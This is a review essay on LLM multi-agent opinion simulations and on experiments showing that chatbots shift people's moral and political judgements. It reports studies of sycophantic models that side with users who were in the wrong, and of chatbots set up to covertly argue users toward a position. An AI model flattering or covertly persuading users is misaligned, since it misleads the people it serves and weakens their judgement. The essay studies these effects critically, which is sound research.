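Qiu and colleagues describe no run of this simulation without the authority, which would be needed to show that the authority caused the convergence. In such a run, the agents could restate their beliefs for 200 rounds without consulting anyone. If they still drifted to 0.9, the likely cause would be GPT-4.1-nano's own view of Ginsburg. The agents could also read each other's statements directly, which would test whether a central adviser matters. Or they could consult an authority that never sees their beliefs, which would remove the feedback but keep the adviser.

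Plain copying could produce a similar pattern. Suppose that in every round each of 100 agents adopts the statement of a randomly chosen agent, with no expert and no persuasion. Some statements disappear permanently by chance. If there are two camps of 50, one takes over after about 139 rounds on average, and if the camps started near the ends of the scale, everyone ends up near 0.1 or 0.9. Copying in the simulation was not random, but the prompt included an instruction for the authority to choose among the existing beliefs. Repeated runs on one topic could distinguish random copying, which would make the winning camp vary from run to run, from a leaning in the model, which would take the group to the same end each time.

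The prompts also pushed opinions towards the ends of the scale by instructing agents to take an unambiguous stance and not to call the issue complex. An agent with growing doubts therefore had no way to express them. The ends of the scale are not always extreme, however. On Ginsburg's refusal to retire, one end is that it was catastrophic, and the other is that it was a personal choice that does not diminish her legacy, which many people would call a moderate view.

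In an alternative version, only the authority was an LLM, and the people were simulated by equations that updated their beliefs by the rules of probability. Their average belief that Barack Obama was a good president rose from 0.5 to 0.89. Nothing in the equations favored either view of Obama, so the rise must have come either from the authority's leaning or from small chance deviations that double counting magnified.

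Qiu and colleagues also report a design they abandoned. Simulated users talked to an LLM tutor and then added to and reordered a shared list of 100 statements. In two of three runs, a single topic eventually filled the list, research integrity in one and the thalamus, a part of the brain, in the other. The program deleted everything below the hundredth place, and when the researchers removed this rule, this lock-in disappeared. Their main simulation also needs to be checked for whether its results depend on a rule of this kind.

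The agents also never encountered new evidence, so the simulation shows convergence but does not test for lock-in in the strict sense. Qiu and colleagues leave that test to later work.

### Agents with nobody to advise them

LLM agents also converge without an authority. In a 2023 study by Chuang and colleagues, ten GPT-3.5 agents discussed 15 topics with known answers, including whether global warming is a conspiracy, for 100 steps. Their opening opinions were spread evenly across the scale (standard deviation 1.49). Their final opinions averaged −1.33 (standard deviation 0.60) when the prompt presented a false claim, and 0.52 (standard deviation 0.66) when it presented the true claim on the same topic.

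Chuang and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards accurate information. But the agents accepted true claims less firmly than they rejected false ones, which a bias towards the truth alone should not have produced. Every prompt attributed the claim to "Theory XYZ", and that label may have made the agents less likely to accept any claim.

The agents' opinions converged except when one sentence in the prompt told them to believe only what supported their existing views and to dismiss everything else. That instruction raised the final standard deviation of opinions to 1.24 for false claims and 1.52 for true ones.

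Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, chose topics that people dispute, such as euthanasia, veganism, bitcoin and remote work. They ran 764 experiments, mainly with Gemini 2.0 Flash, in which 20 agents exchanged messages with their neighbours in a network for 80 rounds. In the discussions of bitcoin, the standard deviation of the agents' opinions fell from about 0.4 to about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

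DeGroot's rule, which predicts a group's final opinion from its members' opening ones, did not work for these language-model agents. It correctly classified 32% of final opinions as for, neutral or against, when guessing would get 33% right. The topic mattered much more. Groups that began mostly in favour of bitcoin could turn against it, while groups that began against it tended to stay against it. On veganism, groups tended to move towards approval.

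The same rule did predict how fast the agents would agree. Under DeGroot's rule, disagreement halves in roughly this many rounds:

halving time = ln 2 / (−ln |λ₂|)

Here λ₂ is the second-largest eigenvalue of the table of weights. Its size is close to 1 when a network has few connections or its members listen mostly to themselves. At 0.9, disagreement halves in about 6.6 rounds, and at 0.7 in about 1.9. The agents' halving times closely matched the formula, so the network determined how quickly they agreed. The language model strongly influenced what they agreed on.

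The wording of the prompt also mattered here. The final standard deviation averaged 0.083 when the prompt set the weight of an agent's own previous opinion at 80% or 60%, and 0.165 when it described agents as self-confident or open-minded without giving numbers.

Some groups of agents reach opinions that averaging could not produce. If five people hold opinions between 0.1 and 0.5 and only average with each other, they cannot arrive at 0.6. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) reports that agents from some model families leave the range of their opening opinions because an anchor inside the model pulls them outside it. In other families, the anchor coincides with the opening opinion, and the agents stay within the range, as the Friedkin-Johnsen rule predicts. This may explain why He and colleagues, whose work the paper discusses, found LLM conversations largely consistent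 with that rule.

With other models, opinions may hardly move. In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026) had 100 agents debate the ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after its owners replace every part. The agents started in two camps, and the networks ranged from one where they mainly met opponents to one where they mainly met their own side. The researchers repeated each 100-round simulation ten times.

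Agents played by Llama 3.2 3B moved towards agreeing that the ship was the same. When they met mainly opponents, this happened even if 90 of the 100 had begun by strongly disagreeing. Agents played by Gemma 3 4B barely changed their opinions in any network unless the prompt told them what their neighbours thought, and then the network made a large difference. A researcher using Llama might conclude that contact between camps dissolves disagreement, while one using Gemma in the basic version would conclude that contact does nothing. Llama's agents may also have moved partly because the model tends to agree with statements it is given. Reversing the statement would help to test this, though in an earlier study Cau and colleagues found that the effect of such a reversal depended heavily on the model.

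The form of the answer can change the outcome too. In *On the Principles behind Opinion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cisneros-Velarde (2024) had 18 agents decide over 90 rounds how much funding an item deserved. Agents that had to choose between full, partial and no funding mostly agreed on partial funding. Those that answered in their own words kept more varied opinions. In one set of free-form runs with Llama 3, the item was "destructive bombs", and 16 of the 18 agents initially favoured full funding. By the end, 83% of the agents gave the bombs nothing or refused to name an amount. For a neutral item, none did, and 93% settled on partial funding. Cisneros-Velarde attributes these results to the models' tendencies to compromise and to raise ethical concerns. In the multiple-choice version, the ethical concerns had no visible effect.

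### Simulated groups beside real ones

People might also agree this readily, in which case the simulations would be realistic. To find out, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *DEBATE*, collected discussions from 2,788 Americans in 697 groups of four. Each group discussed one of 107 controversial topics, such as whether euthanasia can be justified. Participants first privately rated their agreement from 1 to 6. Over three rounds, each wrote public posts and chatted for four minutes with every other member of the group, then rated their agreement again.

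The researchers then built a "digital twin" of each participant by giving an LLM the person's demographic details, opening opinion, reasons and first post. The four twins held the rest of the discussion among themselves.

Real groups converged only a little. The standard deviation of private opinions within a group fell by 0.10 on average, compared with 0.34 in groups played by Llama 3.1 8B. In public posts it fell by 0.08 for people and 0.18 for the model, but the standard errors (0.17 and 0.14) are large relative to that gap. People moved towards their partners' views, and their simulated twins moved the same way but too far. One participant began and ended the discussion convinced that mainstream news was biased and controlled by billionaires. That participant's twin wrote that it had changed its mind and finished at the opposite end of the scale.

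An excess of this size can become much larger over many discussions. Suppose a group starts with a standard deviation of 1.5 on the six-point scale and loses the same proportion of it in every discussion. After ten discussions, people would keep about 50% of their original disagreement and the twins about 8%. Real discussions probably have less effect as they accumulate, but a flaw that looks tolerable in one half-hour discussion could still dominate the results of a 200-round simulation.

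Training on real conversations helps. When DEBATE fine-tuned Llama on messages from other groups, the fall in standard deviation became 0.11 in public posts and 0.06 in private opinions, so the model converged slightly less than people did in private. Fine-tuning also helped two other small models, including on topics absent from the training data. However, DEBATE covers short conversations among strangers with no expert or chatbot to consult, so it doesn't test whether simulated people also overreact to an authority.

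Simulated people may be unpersuasive as well as easily persuaded. *Testing the Limits of Large Language Models in Debating Humans* (Flamino, Modi and colleagues, 2024) reports preregistered games in which players debated towards a consensus. Each game had six people, six LLM agents, or three of each. The agents blended in and kept to the topic better than people did, but people found them less convincing and less confident than human players. A simulation whose agents give way too easily and argue too weakly could get the overall amount of convergence roughly right because the two errors offset each other.

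### Critics, defenders and repairs

Most researchers have not made comparisons as careful as DEBATE's. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, reviewed 35 papers that used interacting LLM agents to simulate human behaviour. Fifteen relied entirely on subjective checks, such as whether the agents seemed believable, and 22 used them as their only main form of validation. Some asked an LLM to judge how realistic another LLM was. Most relied on a single run, even though the same prompt can produce different answers. None included the tests needed to identify which settings drove the results.

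Their deeper objection is that researchers often validate simulations of opinion change by checking whether the posts read as if people wrote them, when accuracy depends on whether agents react to each other as people would. One of the reviewed studies reproduced the herd effect on Reddit, in which an early like or dislike attracts more of the same, but the effect was stronger among agents than among people.

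By these standards, Qiu and colleagues did better than most on repetition, with eight runs. But they made no quantitative comparison with human groups, and they used a model from the same family as the agents to score the beliefs. The number of replies needed helps to explain such shortcuts. With 100 agents, 200 rounds and two replies per agent in each round, a single run takes about 40,000 replies before any scoring. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) nevertheless calls for more checking.

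People who build these simulations usually concede that they are unrealistic but defend them as useful. Yazici and colleagues point out that experiments on human networks are slow and expensive, and hope LLMs can be a cheap, controllable substitute. Qiu and colleagues say they meant theirs to show how lock-in might happen and to build intuition. Some LLM simulations have also done well when tested against real data. According to *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, a system called OpinioNet reproduced opinion changes on social media better than the Friedkin-Johnsen and Hegselmann-Krause rules did.

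Even Larooij and Törnberg, who are critics of LLM simulations, see some promise in them. Older agent-based models treat a society like a flock of starlings, in which each bird responds to its neighbours and a pattern emerges. People, unlike starlings, also notice the pattern, name it and argue about it, and LLM agents could represent this. But Larooij and Törnberg doubt that LLM simulations work well as thought experiments. Thomas Schelling's model of segregation is informative because its rules are simple enough that a reader can see why the result follows. Nobody can trace in that way why 100 copies of GPT-4.1-nano come to agree about Ginsburg.

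One attempted repair gives agents something to hold on to. In Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *SCIOMIND*, each agent has an anchor that it forms from its memories:

new belief = (1 − ρ) × [(1 − λ) × current belief + λ × neighbours' influence] + ρ × anchor

The anchoring strength ρ lies between 0.05 and 0.5 and depends on the agent's simulated personality, while λ measures its openness to influence. If the anchor were always the agent's initial opinion, this would be a form of the Friedkin-Johnsen rule. Suppose an agent starts at 0.1, its neighbours' influence stays at 0.6, λ is 0.5 and ρ is 0.3. With a fixed anchor, the agent settles at about 0.37. If the anchor gradually follows the agent's current belief, as in one of Yang and colleagues' versions, it only slows convergence, and the agent eventually reaches 0.6.

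In a simulated debate about the overturning of *Roe v. Wade*, the agents kept disagreeing and did not drift to either side. But social scientists had helped adjust the anchoring strength until the patterns looked realistic, so some of that disagreement came from the tuning. The agents were also much calmer than people on Twitter, and Yang and colleagues suggest this may be partly due to the AI supplier's safety policy.

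In a second case, 43 agents discussed Australia's ban on social media for children. Entropy, a measure of how evenly opinions are distributed over categories, fell from about 2.3 to 1.3, which is like going from five equally common opinions to about two and a half. The formula may have contributed to this because, as printed, it counts a neighbour with a very distant opinion as neutral instead of leaving that neighbour out, which draws agents towards the middle. In a third case, a simulated US presidential election, 27 of the 32 citizen agents ended up supporting the Democratic Party, a far more lopsided result than American elections produce.

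### What the model may have contributed

Agreement among the agents is the weakest evidence for a feedback loop. LLM agents often agree even with no authority present, and in the DEBATE comparison they agreed more than people did. The view they agree on is also doubtful evidence, because it varies with the model and topic even when the opening opinions are the same. In the simulation by Qiu and colleagues, the ban on calling an issue complex could explain some of the movement to the ends of the scale.

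The network's effect on how quickly agents agree seems more reliable, because Yazici and colleagues set the weights themselves and the agents followed a formula that nobody had fitted to them. Even this effect may not carry over to models like Gemma, whose agents hardly changed their opinions in the basic version.

A model's leaning is an artefact only when the model is standing in for a person. Real chatbots have default views on subjects such as veganism and can pass them on to users. LLM agents also run accounts on X, as Cau and colleagues note, and when these accounts talk to each other, their readiness to agree is a real feature of the platform. In the lock-in simulation, GPT-4.1-nano played both the adviser and the 100 members of the public, so any leaning it had was realistic in the adviser but an artefact in the public.

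A better test would keep an ordinary chatbot as the authority and have people, or at least agents trained on people's conversations, play the other parts. If the group converged only when the authority was present, the authority would be a much more likely cause. Comparing an authority that learns from the group with one that does not would show whether the feedback loop contributes to the convergence.

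## Experiments on moral judgement

Simulated people often change their minds too easily, so measuring how far LLMs move moral judgement requires experiments with real people. An early one dates from December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release. In *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT several times, in slightly different words, whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it.

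Each participant read one of these answers and then judged one of two trolley problems. In the first, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone switches it to a track where it will kill one. In the second, the only way to stop it is to push a large stranger off a bridge onto the track. Most people normally approve of the switch and disapprove of the push. The advice changed judgements on both problems and reversed the majority view on the push. It had almost the same effect whether participants knew it came from ChatGPT or thought it came from a "moral advisor".

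Participants underestimated this effect. When asked what they would have thought without the advice, 80% said they would have made the same judgement, but the judgements they said they would have made still differed according to the advice they had read. Only 67% thought the other participants would have judged the same way without advice.

Krügel and colleagues recruited 1,851 people but analysed only the 767 who could correctly say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was. People who had forgotten the advice were probably less affected by it, so the average effect across everyone recruited may have been smaller. The experiment shows that opposite advice led to different judgements. Because everyone got advice, it does not show how far either kind moved people from what they would otherwise have thought. The researchers did not measure the judgements again later.

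Researchers reused ChatGPT's old answers to the bridge problem in a follow-up study, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), because ChatGPT had since learned to recognise the problem and no longer took a side. After they removed the argument from the answers, the recommendation alone still influenced people's judgements. However, Landes, Francis and Everett found that people seldom adopted moral advice that came with bad reasons, so reasons can still weaken advice.

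*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) extended the work to other decisions in two studies with 1,925 people. ChatGPT's advice had much the same effect as an expert's, but decisions based on negative emotions were harder to change. This gives some support to the view that emotion protects moral judgements. People who were more afraid of being wrong followed advice more, whereas trust in AI made no difference.

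### Models built to argue one side

The trolley problems contrast rule-based morality, which philosophers call deontology, with outcome-based morality, or utilitarianism. In deontology, some acts are wrong even if they do more good than harm, while in utilitarianism the right act is the one that leaves people best off overall. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built one version of GPT-4o that always argued from rules and another that always argued from outcomes. They then tested whether users moved toward the view their version argued for.

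One trolley problem cannot measure these leanings. Someone who approves of pushing the stranger may care a great deal about saving lives, or may just not mind harming people very much. Lyu and colleagues therefore used 20 dilemmas and a method called process dissociation, which Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski introduced in 2013. In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act has the better outcome, so the two ideas conflict. In the other ten, a similar act has a worse outcome, so both ideas condemn it. A conflicting dilemma might ask about torturing a suspect to find a bomb, for example, and its counterpart about torturing a suspect to prevent some vandalism. The two leanings are then:

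outcome-based leaning = share of harms rejected when the ideas agree − share rejected when they conflict

rule-based leaning = share of harms rejected when the ideas conflict / (1 − outcome-based leaning)

Suppose a woman rejects nine of ten harms that are wrong on both outcome-based and rule-based grounds, and five of ten on which the two conflict. Her outcome-based leaning is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and her rule-based leaning is 0.5 / 0.6 = 0.83. Later she rejects only three of the conflicting harms. If she still rejects nine of the others, her outcome-based leaning has risen to 0.6 and her rule-based leaning has fallen to 0.75, so the main change is that she gives outcomes more weight. If she rejects only seven of the others, her outcome-based leaning is still 0.4 but her rule-based leaning has fallen to 0.5, so she has just become less bothered by harm.

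Lyu and colleagues recruited 160 people for their first experiment and analysed data from 124. Most of the others had missed a session. Participants first answered all 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the two models before giving a verdict. Each person had about 50 exchanges with the model in total. Two weeks after that, they answered the same dilemmas alone again.

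Right after the discussions, people who had talked to the rule-based model leaned much more towards rule-based judgement than the other group (d = 0.90), and those who had talked to the outcome-based model leaned much more towards outcome-based judgement (d = 0.98). Two weeks later, these differences had fallen to 0.53 and 0.73. The table gives the average scores, standardised so that the overall average is about 0, with the standard deviation across people in brackets.

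| Leaning | Model discussed with | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | Rule-based | −0.23 (0.87) | 0.60 (0.84) | 0.37 (0.94) |
| Rule-based | Outcome-based | −0.25 (0.77) | −0.30 (1.14) | −0.15 (1.05) |
| Outcome-based | Outcome-based | −0.24 (0.78) | 0.60 (0.95) | 0.44 (1.05) |
| Outcome-based | Rule-based | −0.18 (0.75) | −0.34 (0.97) | −0.33 (1.04) |

With the other group's change subtracted, these averages imply that 57% of the original effect persisted for the rule-based leaning and 83% for the outcome-based one. Lyu and colleagues describe the decay as slight, which is fair for the outcome-based leaning but not for the rule-based one.

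This first experiment had no group that went without a model, but its two groups can be compared with each other. If answering the dilemmas again had alone raised people's rule-based leaning, for instance, it should have risen in both groups, but it barely changed among those who talked to the outcome-based model. Without a group that used no model, however, the experiment can't show how much of the later difference between the groups came from each model.

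The second experiment, with 274 Americans, did include a control group that answered the dilemmas alone. Compared with this group, people who talked to the rule-based model leaned more towards rules (d = 0.77) and less towards outcomes (d = −0.75). Those who talked to the outcome-based model leaned more towards outcomes (d = 0.67), but their leaning towards rules was unchanged. However, Lyu and colleagues did not retest these participants later, so neither experiment compares lasting change with a group that never used a model.

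### From dilemmas to policies

The second experiment also tested whether the new leanings carried over to politics. After the dilemmas, participants rated 11 policies that their local government might introduce, including compulsory organ donation, a ban on private gun ownership and the torture of terrorists. The models had not discussed any of these policies. Lyu and colleagues estimated that the rule-based model, by strengthening people's rule-based leaning, reduced their willingness to vote for each of the 11. The reduction ranged from about 0.2 to 0.5 points on a seven-point scale and was largest for abortion rights. The outcome-based model had no such effect on any policy, perhaps because people disagree about what a policy's outcomes would be.

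Lyu and colleagues think that people with a stronger rule-based leaning worry more about doing something wrong than about failing to do good, and so prefer to leave things as they are. This would explain why support fell for both policies that liberals like and policies that conservatives like. A simpler explanation is that participants may have got used to saying no, because they had just discussed 20 harmful acts with a model that kept objecting to them. Every item proposed something new, so either tendency would have lowered support. If half the items had proposed repealing a policy, researchers could have told the two explanations apart.

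The estimates are also indirect. Each is the model's effect on a person's leaning multiplied by the association between that leaning and support for the policy. Lyu and colleagues randomly assigned the models but not the leanings, so that association could partly reflect other differences between people, such as religion. The rule-based model also lowered outcome-based leaning, so the indirect effect through one leaning is not the total change in support.

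### How deep the change went

Lyu and colleagues say that the lasting effects suggest "deep internalization rather than superficial agreement". Participants gave their last answers alone, two weeks after the discussion, so they were unlikely to be agreeing out of politeness to the chatbot. The policy results also suggest that the discussions affected more than the answers to particular dilemmas, at least for an hour or so.

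But the final test used the same 20 dilemmas that people had discussed. Someone might remember deciding that torture was wrong in the bomb case, or remember the model's argument, and still judge a new case as she would have before. Lyu and colleagues argue that two weeks is long enough to limit such memory effects. Keeping half the dilemmas out of the discussions would have tested whether judgements changed on those too.

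The models were also unusually one-sided. Each produced arguments from the same principle 20 times in a row, and participants saw no opposing arguments. An ordinary chatbot might present several views, and its user might also talk to her family. The experiment therefore shows what a company could do if it built a model around one moral theory, but it doesn't show that today's chatbots do this.

With 124 people, the estimates are rough. The 95% confidence interval for the later difference in rule-based leaning runs from about 0.2 to 0.9, so the lasting effect could be small or very large. The follow-up period of two weeks was also short. If the effects kept shrinking at the same rate, about 11% of the difference in rule-based leaning and 47% of the difference in outcome-based leaning would remain after eight weeks. But decay often slows over time, and a single later test cannot show whether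 it did here.

Even if participants had internalised their new position, that would not show lock-in, because nobody gave them a good argument against it. A short conversation with the opposite model at two weeks could easily have tested this. If it had moved them back just as far, their new leaning would be better described as the result of their most recent conversation.

### A second test after two weeks

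Another experiment with a delayed test used everyday wrongs instead of life-and-death dilemmas. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people at the University of Hong Kong rate how immoral eight acts were, from 1 to 9, such as a manager promoting a relative who worked badly or a teacher hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler. After rating four of the acts, participants discussed each one for five minutes with a chatbot that secretly tried to change their rating. After rating the other four, they chatted about something harmless, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

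The chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for severity if it was below. High ratings fell from an average of 7.48 to 6.98 right after the conversation and to 6.81 about two weeks later. Low ratings rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67. The follow-up included 47 people, only 26 of whom had given low ratings. Teng and colleagues conclude that the effects lasted and even grew stronger.

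Regression to the mean can be mistaken for persuasion here, because it moves ratings in the same direction as the chatbot does. Unusually high ratings tend to be partly due to chance, so someone who gives an act an 8 one day will often give it a 7 on another, even without the chatbot.

Teng and colleagues checked for this by splitting the control acts into those with high and low first ratings. During the five-minute conversation, ratings changed only for the acts that people discussed with the persuasive chatbot, so the immediate effect looks real. Over the next two weeks, however, ratings that had started high fell significantly for control acts but stayed about the same for discussed acts. Teng and colleagues take this as evidence that persuasion lasted, but the gap between discussed and control acts narrowed, so the chatbot's effect on high ratings probably faded somewhat.

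People who spend five minutes talking about a harsh verdict may soften it whoever they are talking to, just because they think of details they had missed. The control chatbot talked about pets, so the experiment cannot separate this effect from that of the arguments. A control chatbot that asked neutral questions about the act could have done so. Participants also rated the two chatbots as equally convincing, which Teng and colleagues interpret as a sign that participants did not notice the persuasion. This is weak evidence, because the two chatbots were discussing different subjects.

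The change was also narrow. Overall, people's views on how severely to punish the wrongdoer shifted slightly at first, but two weeks later they no longer differed from those in the control condition. Someone may therefore come to think the manager did less wrong without wanting him treated differently.

### Shift without convergence

Neither experiment was designed to test for convergence, but the standard deviations that Lyu and colleagues published give a first indication. People who talked to the same model did not end up closer together, although they should have if the model drew everyone towards its own position. Among those who talked to the outcome-based model, the standard deviation of outcome-based leaning rose from 0.78 to 0.95 and then to 1.05. Among those who talked to the rule-based model, the standard deviation of rule-based leaning hardly changed at first and was slightly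 higher after two weeks.

The most likely reason is that some people moved much further than others. But part of the extra spread in rule-based leaning may come from the formula, which becomes unstable when someone's outcome-based leaning is high. A person who rejects all ten harms that both ideas condemn, and one harm on which they conflict, gets a rule-based score of 1. If she rejects nine of those ten instead, her score is 0.5. This instability cannot explain the wider spread in outcome-based leaning, because that score is a simple difference.

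The spread increased more across the whole sample, because the two models shifted participants in opposite directions. The standard deviation of outcome-based leaning rose from about 0.77 to 1.07. The same would happen in a society where different groups used chatbots with different moral principles.

A chatbot like Teng and colleagues' should do the opposite, since it pulls every verdict towards the middle of the scale. The best test would be to compare the standard deviation of all participants' ratings of a given act before and after using the chatbot. Regression to the mean would not distort this comparison, because without any influence as many ratings drift outwards as inwards. Teng and colleagues do not report these standard deviations.

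### Flattery about real quarrels

The experiments so far used models to try to change people's minds. Ordinary chatbots are more likely to agree with their users, which is a particular problem when a user has quarrelled with someone. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) began by measuring how common this is. They used 2,000 posts from Reddit's r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a conflict and ask readers whether they were in the wrong. Readers had decided that all of these posters were in the wrong, but 11 models sided with them 51% of the time on average.

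Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people described a real conflict of their own to a version of GPT-4o over eight rounds. The model treated whatever they had done as justified for half the participants and as unjustified for the other half. The first group rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than the second, and were half a point less willing to repair the relationship. An earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the three statements used to measure this willingness: that they should apologise, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves.

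The effects were larger in the other two experiments, in which people imagined being in a quarrel and read a single reply. After an approving reply, they rated themselves 1.6 to 2.1 points more in the right and were 1.0 to 1.3 points less willing to make amends. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one. People were probably less affected when the quarrel was their own because they knew much more about it than they had told the model.

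In one of these experiments, half the participants believed that a person had written the reply. They trusted it more than those who thought an AI had written it, but the flattery influenced both groups equally. The flattery had a stronger effect on people who considered the adviser objective. This partly supports the idea that advice influences people more when the adviser seems to have no stake in the matter.

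The main weakness is that Cheng and colleagues compared approval only with disapproval, so the results could mean that flattery makes people self-righteous, that criticism makes them doubt themselves, or both. Cheng and colleagues say they left out a neutral condition because people often took neutral replies as approval.

The later paper *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports an extra experiment in which 1,099 people discussed a conflict with either a flattering model or a neutral one. A second step removed any praise from the neutral model's replies. People who talked to the flattering model did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than people who talked to the neutral one. These measures differ from feeling in the right or wanting to apologise, but the result suggests that criticism produced a good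 part of the difference that Cheng and colleagues found.

Cheng and colleagues asked participants about their quarrels only straight after the conversation, and then told them that the model's stance had been assigned as part of the experiment. A follow-up would therefore have measured opinions that the researchers had already tried to correct. The experiments show that one conversation can change what someone intends to do that day, but it is unknown whether fewer of these people went on to apologise.

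The long-run risk depends partly on whether people keep using models that approve of them. In the experiment with real conflicts, participants rated the approving model's replies 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. Companies train their models partly on such ratings, so people's preference for approval could make later models more sycophantic.

### Weeks of personal advice

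If each flattering conversation makes people more certain, twelve should have a larger effect than one. The main experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* tested this over three weeks, with a flattering, a neutral and a challenging model. The researchers chose topics where flattery could do harm, such as refusing to help someone or ending a friendship.

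People with the flattering model showed little sign of growing self-righteousness. They were no more certain of their views than people with the neutral model, and their certainty did not rise over the three weeks. They were also no less willing to admit that they might be wrong (d = 0.01). They were more certain than people with the challenging model, which again suggests that being challenged matters more than being flattered.

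At the end of the study, participants who used the flattering model were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than those who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They were also almost as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to friends and family. This could affect their moral judgement later if it means they hear fewer objections from people who know them, but they spent as much time with others as before.

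The topics varied from session to session and the model kept no memory of earlier conversations, so the experiment did not test what happens when someone keeps returning to the same quarrel, which is when a spiral seems most likely. *Tailored to you* comes closer in one respect, because some of its 992 participants had a chatbot that remembered their earlier sessions. Participants talked to the chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. They came to see it as more competent and closer to them, mostly because of repeated use, and memory added little. The researchers measured attitudes to the chatbot and to advice, but not whether anyone's idea of right and wrong had changed.

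The evidence on repeated advice and the evidence on lasting effects come from different experiments. Lyu et al. and Teng et al. retested participants after two weeks but gave them only one session with a model. In the studies of repeated advice, the final measurements came when the sessions ended. Researchers could combine the two designs fairly easily by repeating the questions a month after the last session. Adding new dilemmas would also let them test for moral deskilling.

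### From people to an AI and back

In all of these experiments, researchers decided what the model would argue. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) instead let an AI learn its bias from people and then pass it on to others. In the main task, participants looked at a set of 12 faces for half a second and said whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad.

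1. Fifty people judged 100 sets each and called 53% of them more sad, a small bias.
2. An image-recognition network trained on these 5,000 judgements called 65% of new sets more sad.
3. Another 50 people, who had called 49.9% of sets more sad when working alone, then saw the network's answer after each of their own. Over 300 rounds, they called 56% more sad on average, and 61% in the last of the six blocks.

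In the third step, people gave their own answer before seeing the network's, so they had learned to see the faces as sadder rather than copying the network. When people took the network's place in the chain, the bias did not grow.

The network exaggerated the bias because the judgements were noisy. Glickman and Sharot showed this by training it on random answers, of which 53% were "more sad". The faces could not predict these answers, so the network's best strategy was to call every set "more sad", which it did. When they trained it on correct answers with the same slight bias, its bias was only 3 percentage points.

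The label also mattered, since people who believed that the network's answers came from another person ended at 55% instead of 61%. In the experiments on moral advice, the source made hardly any difference. People may expect a computer to be better than they are at averaging faces but not at judging right and wrong.

An accurate AI can also improve people's judgement. In a second task, people estimated what share of moving dots was going to the right. Their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points when they worked with an accurate algorithm, while a biased one made them more biased. They thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although the two effects were equally large.

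A third task was closer to social judgement. Glickman and Sharot asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for pictures of financial managers, and 85% of the results showed white men. Before seeing any of these pictures, 100 people picked a white man as the most likely financial manager 32% of the time, and afterwards 38% of the time. People who saw abstract patterns instead showed no such rise.

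These tasks only partly resemble moral judgement. Faces and dots have correct answers, and people have no reason to defend their opinion of them. Someone who judges 300 sets of faces in a row may also pick up a bias that she would notice in a discussion of abortion. Glickman and Sharot did not test whether the bias lasted. They also did not retrain the network on the answers of the people it had influenced, so their experiment covers one cycle of the feedback loop.

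The way the network exaggerated the bias could matter more for moral questions, because people's moral verdicts are noisy in the same sense. Suppose that 53% of people think it wrong to refuse a brother a second loan, and that nothing about the case predicts who will think so. A model that learned to give the single most likely verdict would call the refusal wrong every time, making a slim majority look like a consensus to everyone who asked. A model that learned to say that people disagree would avoid this. Researchers could test which of these a chatbot does by asking it about acts that divide survey respondents almost evenly.

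## Experiments on political opinion

Researchers have tested far more people on political opinion than on moral judgement. In one field experiment, people used a chatbot for eight weeks while it quietly argued against one of their political views. The effect was about a tenth of that produced by a single conversation in which a chatbot argued openly. Chatbots' long-run influence on politics depends a good deal on why these two results differ so much.

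### One session

People can pick up a model's opinion by writing with it. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some of them used a writing assistant that had secretly been set up to suggest text favouring one answer. Both their posts and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards leaned towards that answer. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues later found the same effect with other topics, including the death penalty, and found that warning people about the bias did not prevent the effect.

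Most other experiments use conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political. Compared with that group, ordinary people shifted their partners' ratings by 4.7 points and elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 8.3. The AI shifted them by about 13 points, 4.6 more than the elite debaters. Of those who had opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group.

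The AI seems to have won mainly by supplying more information. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers made it write at human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had spent about eight hours practising against it.

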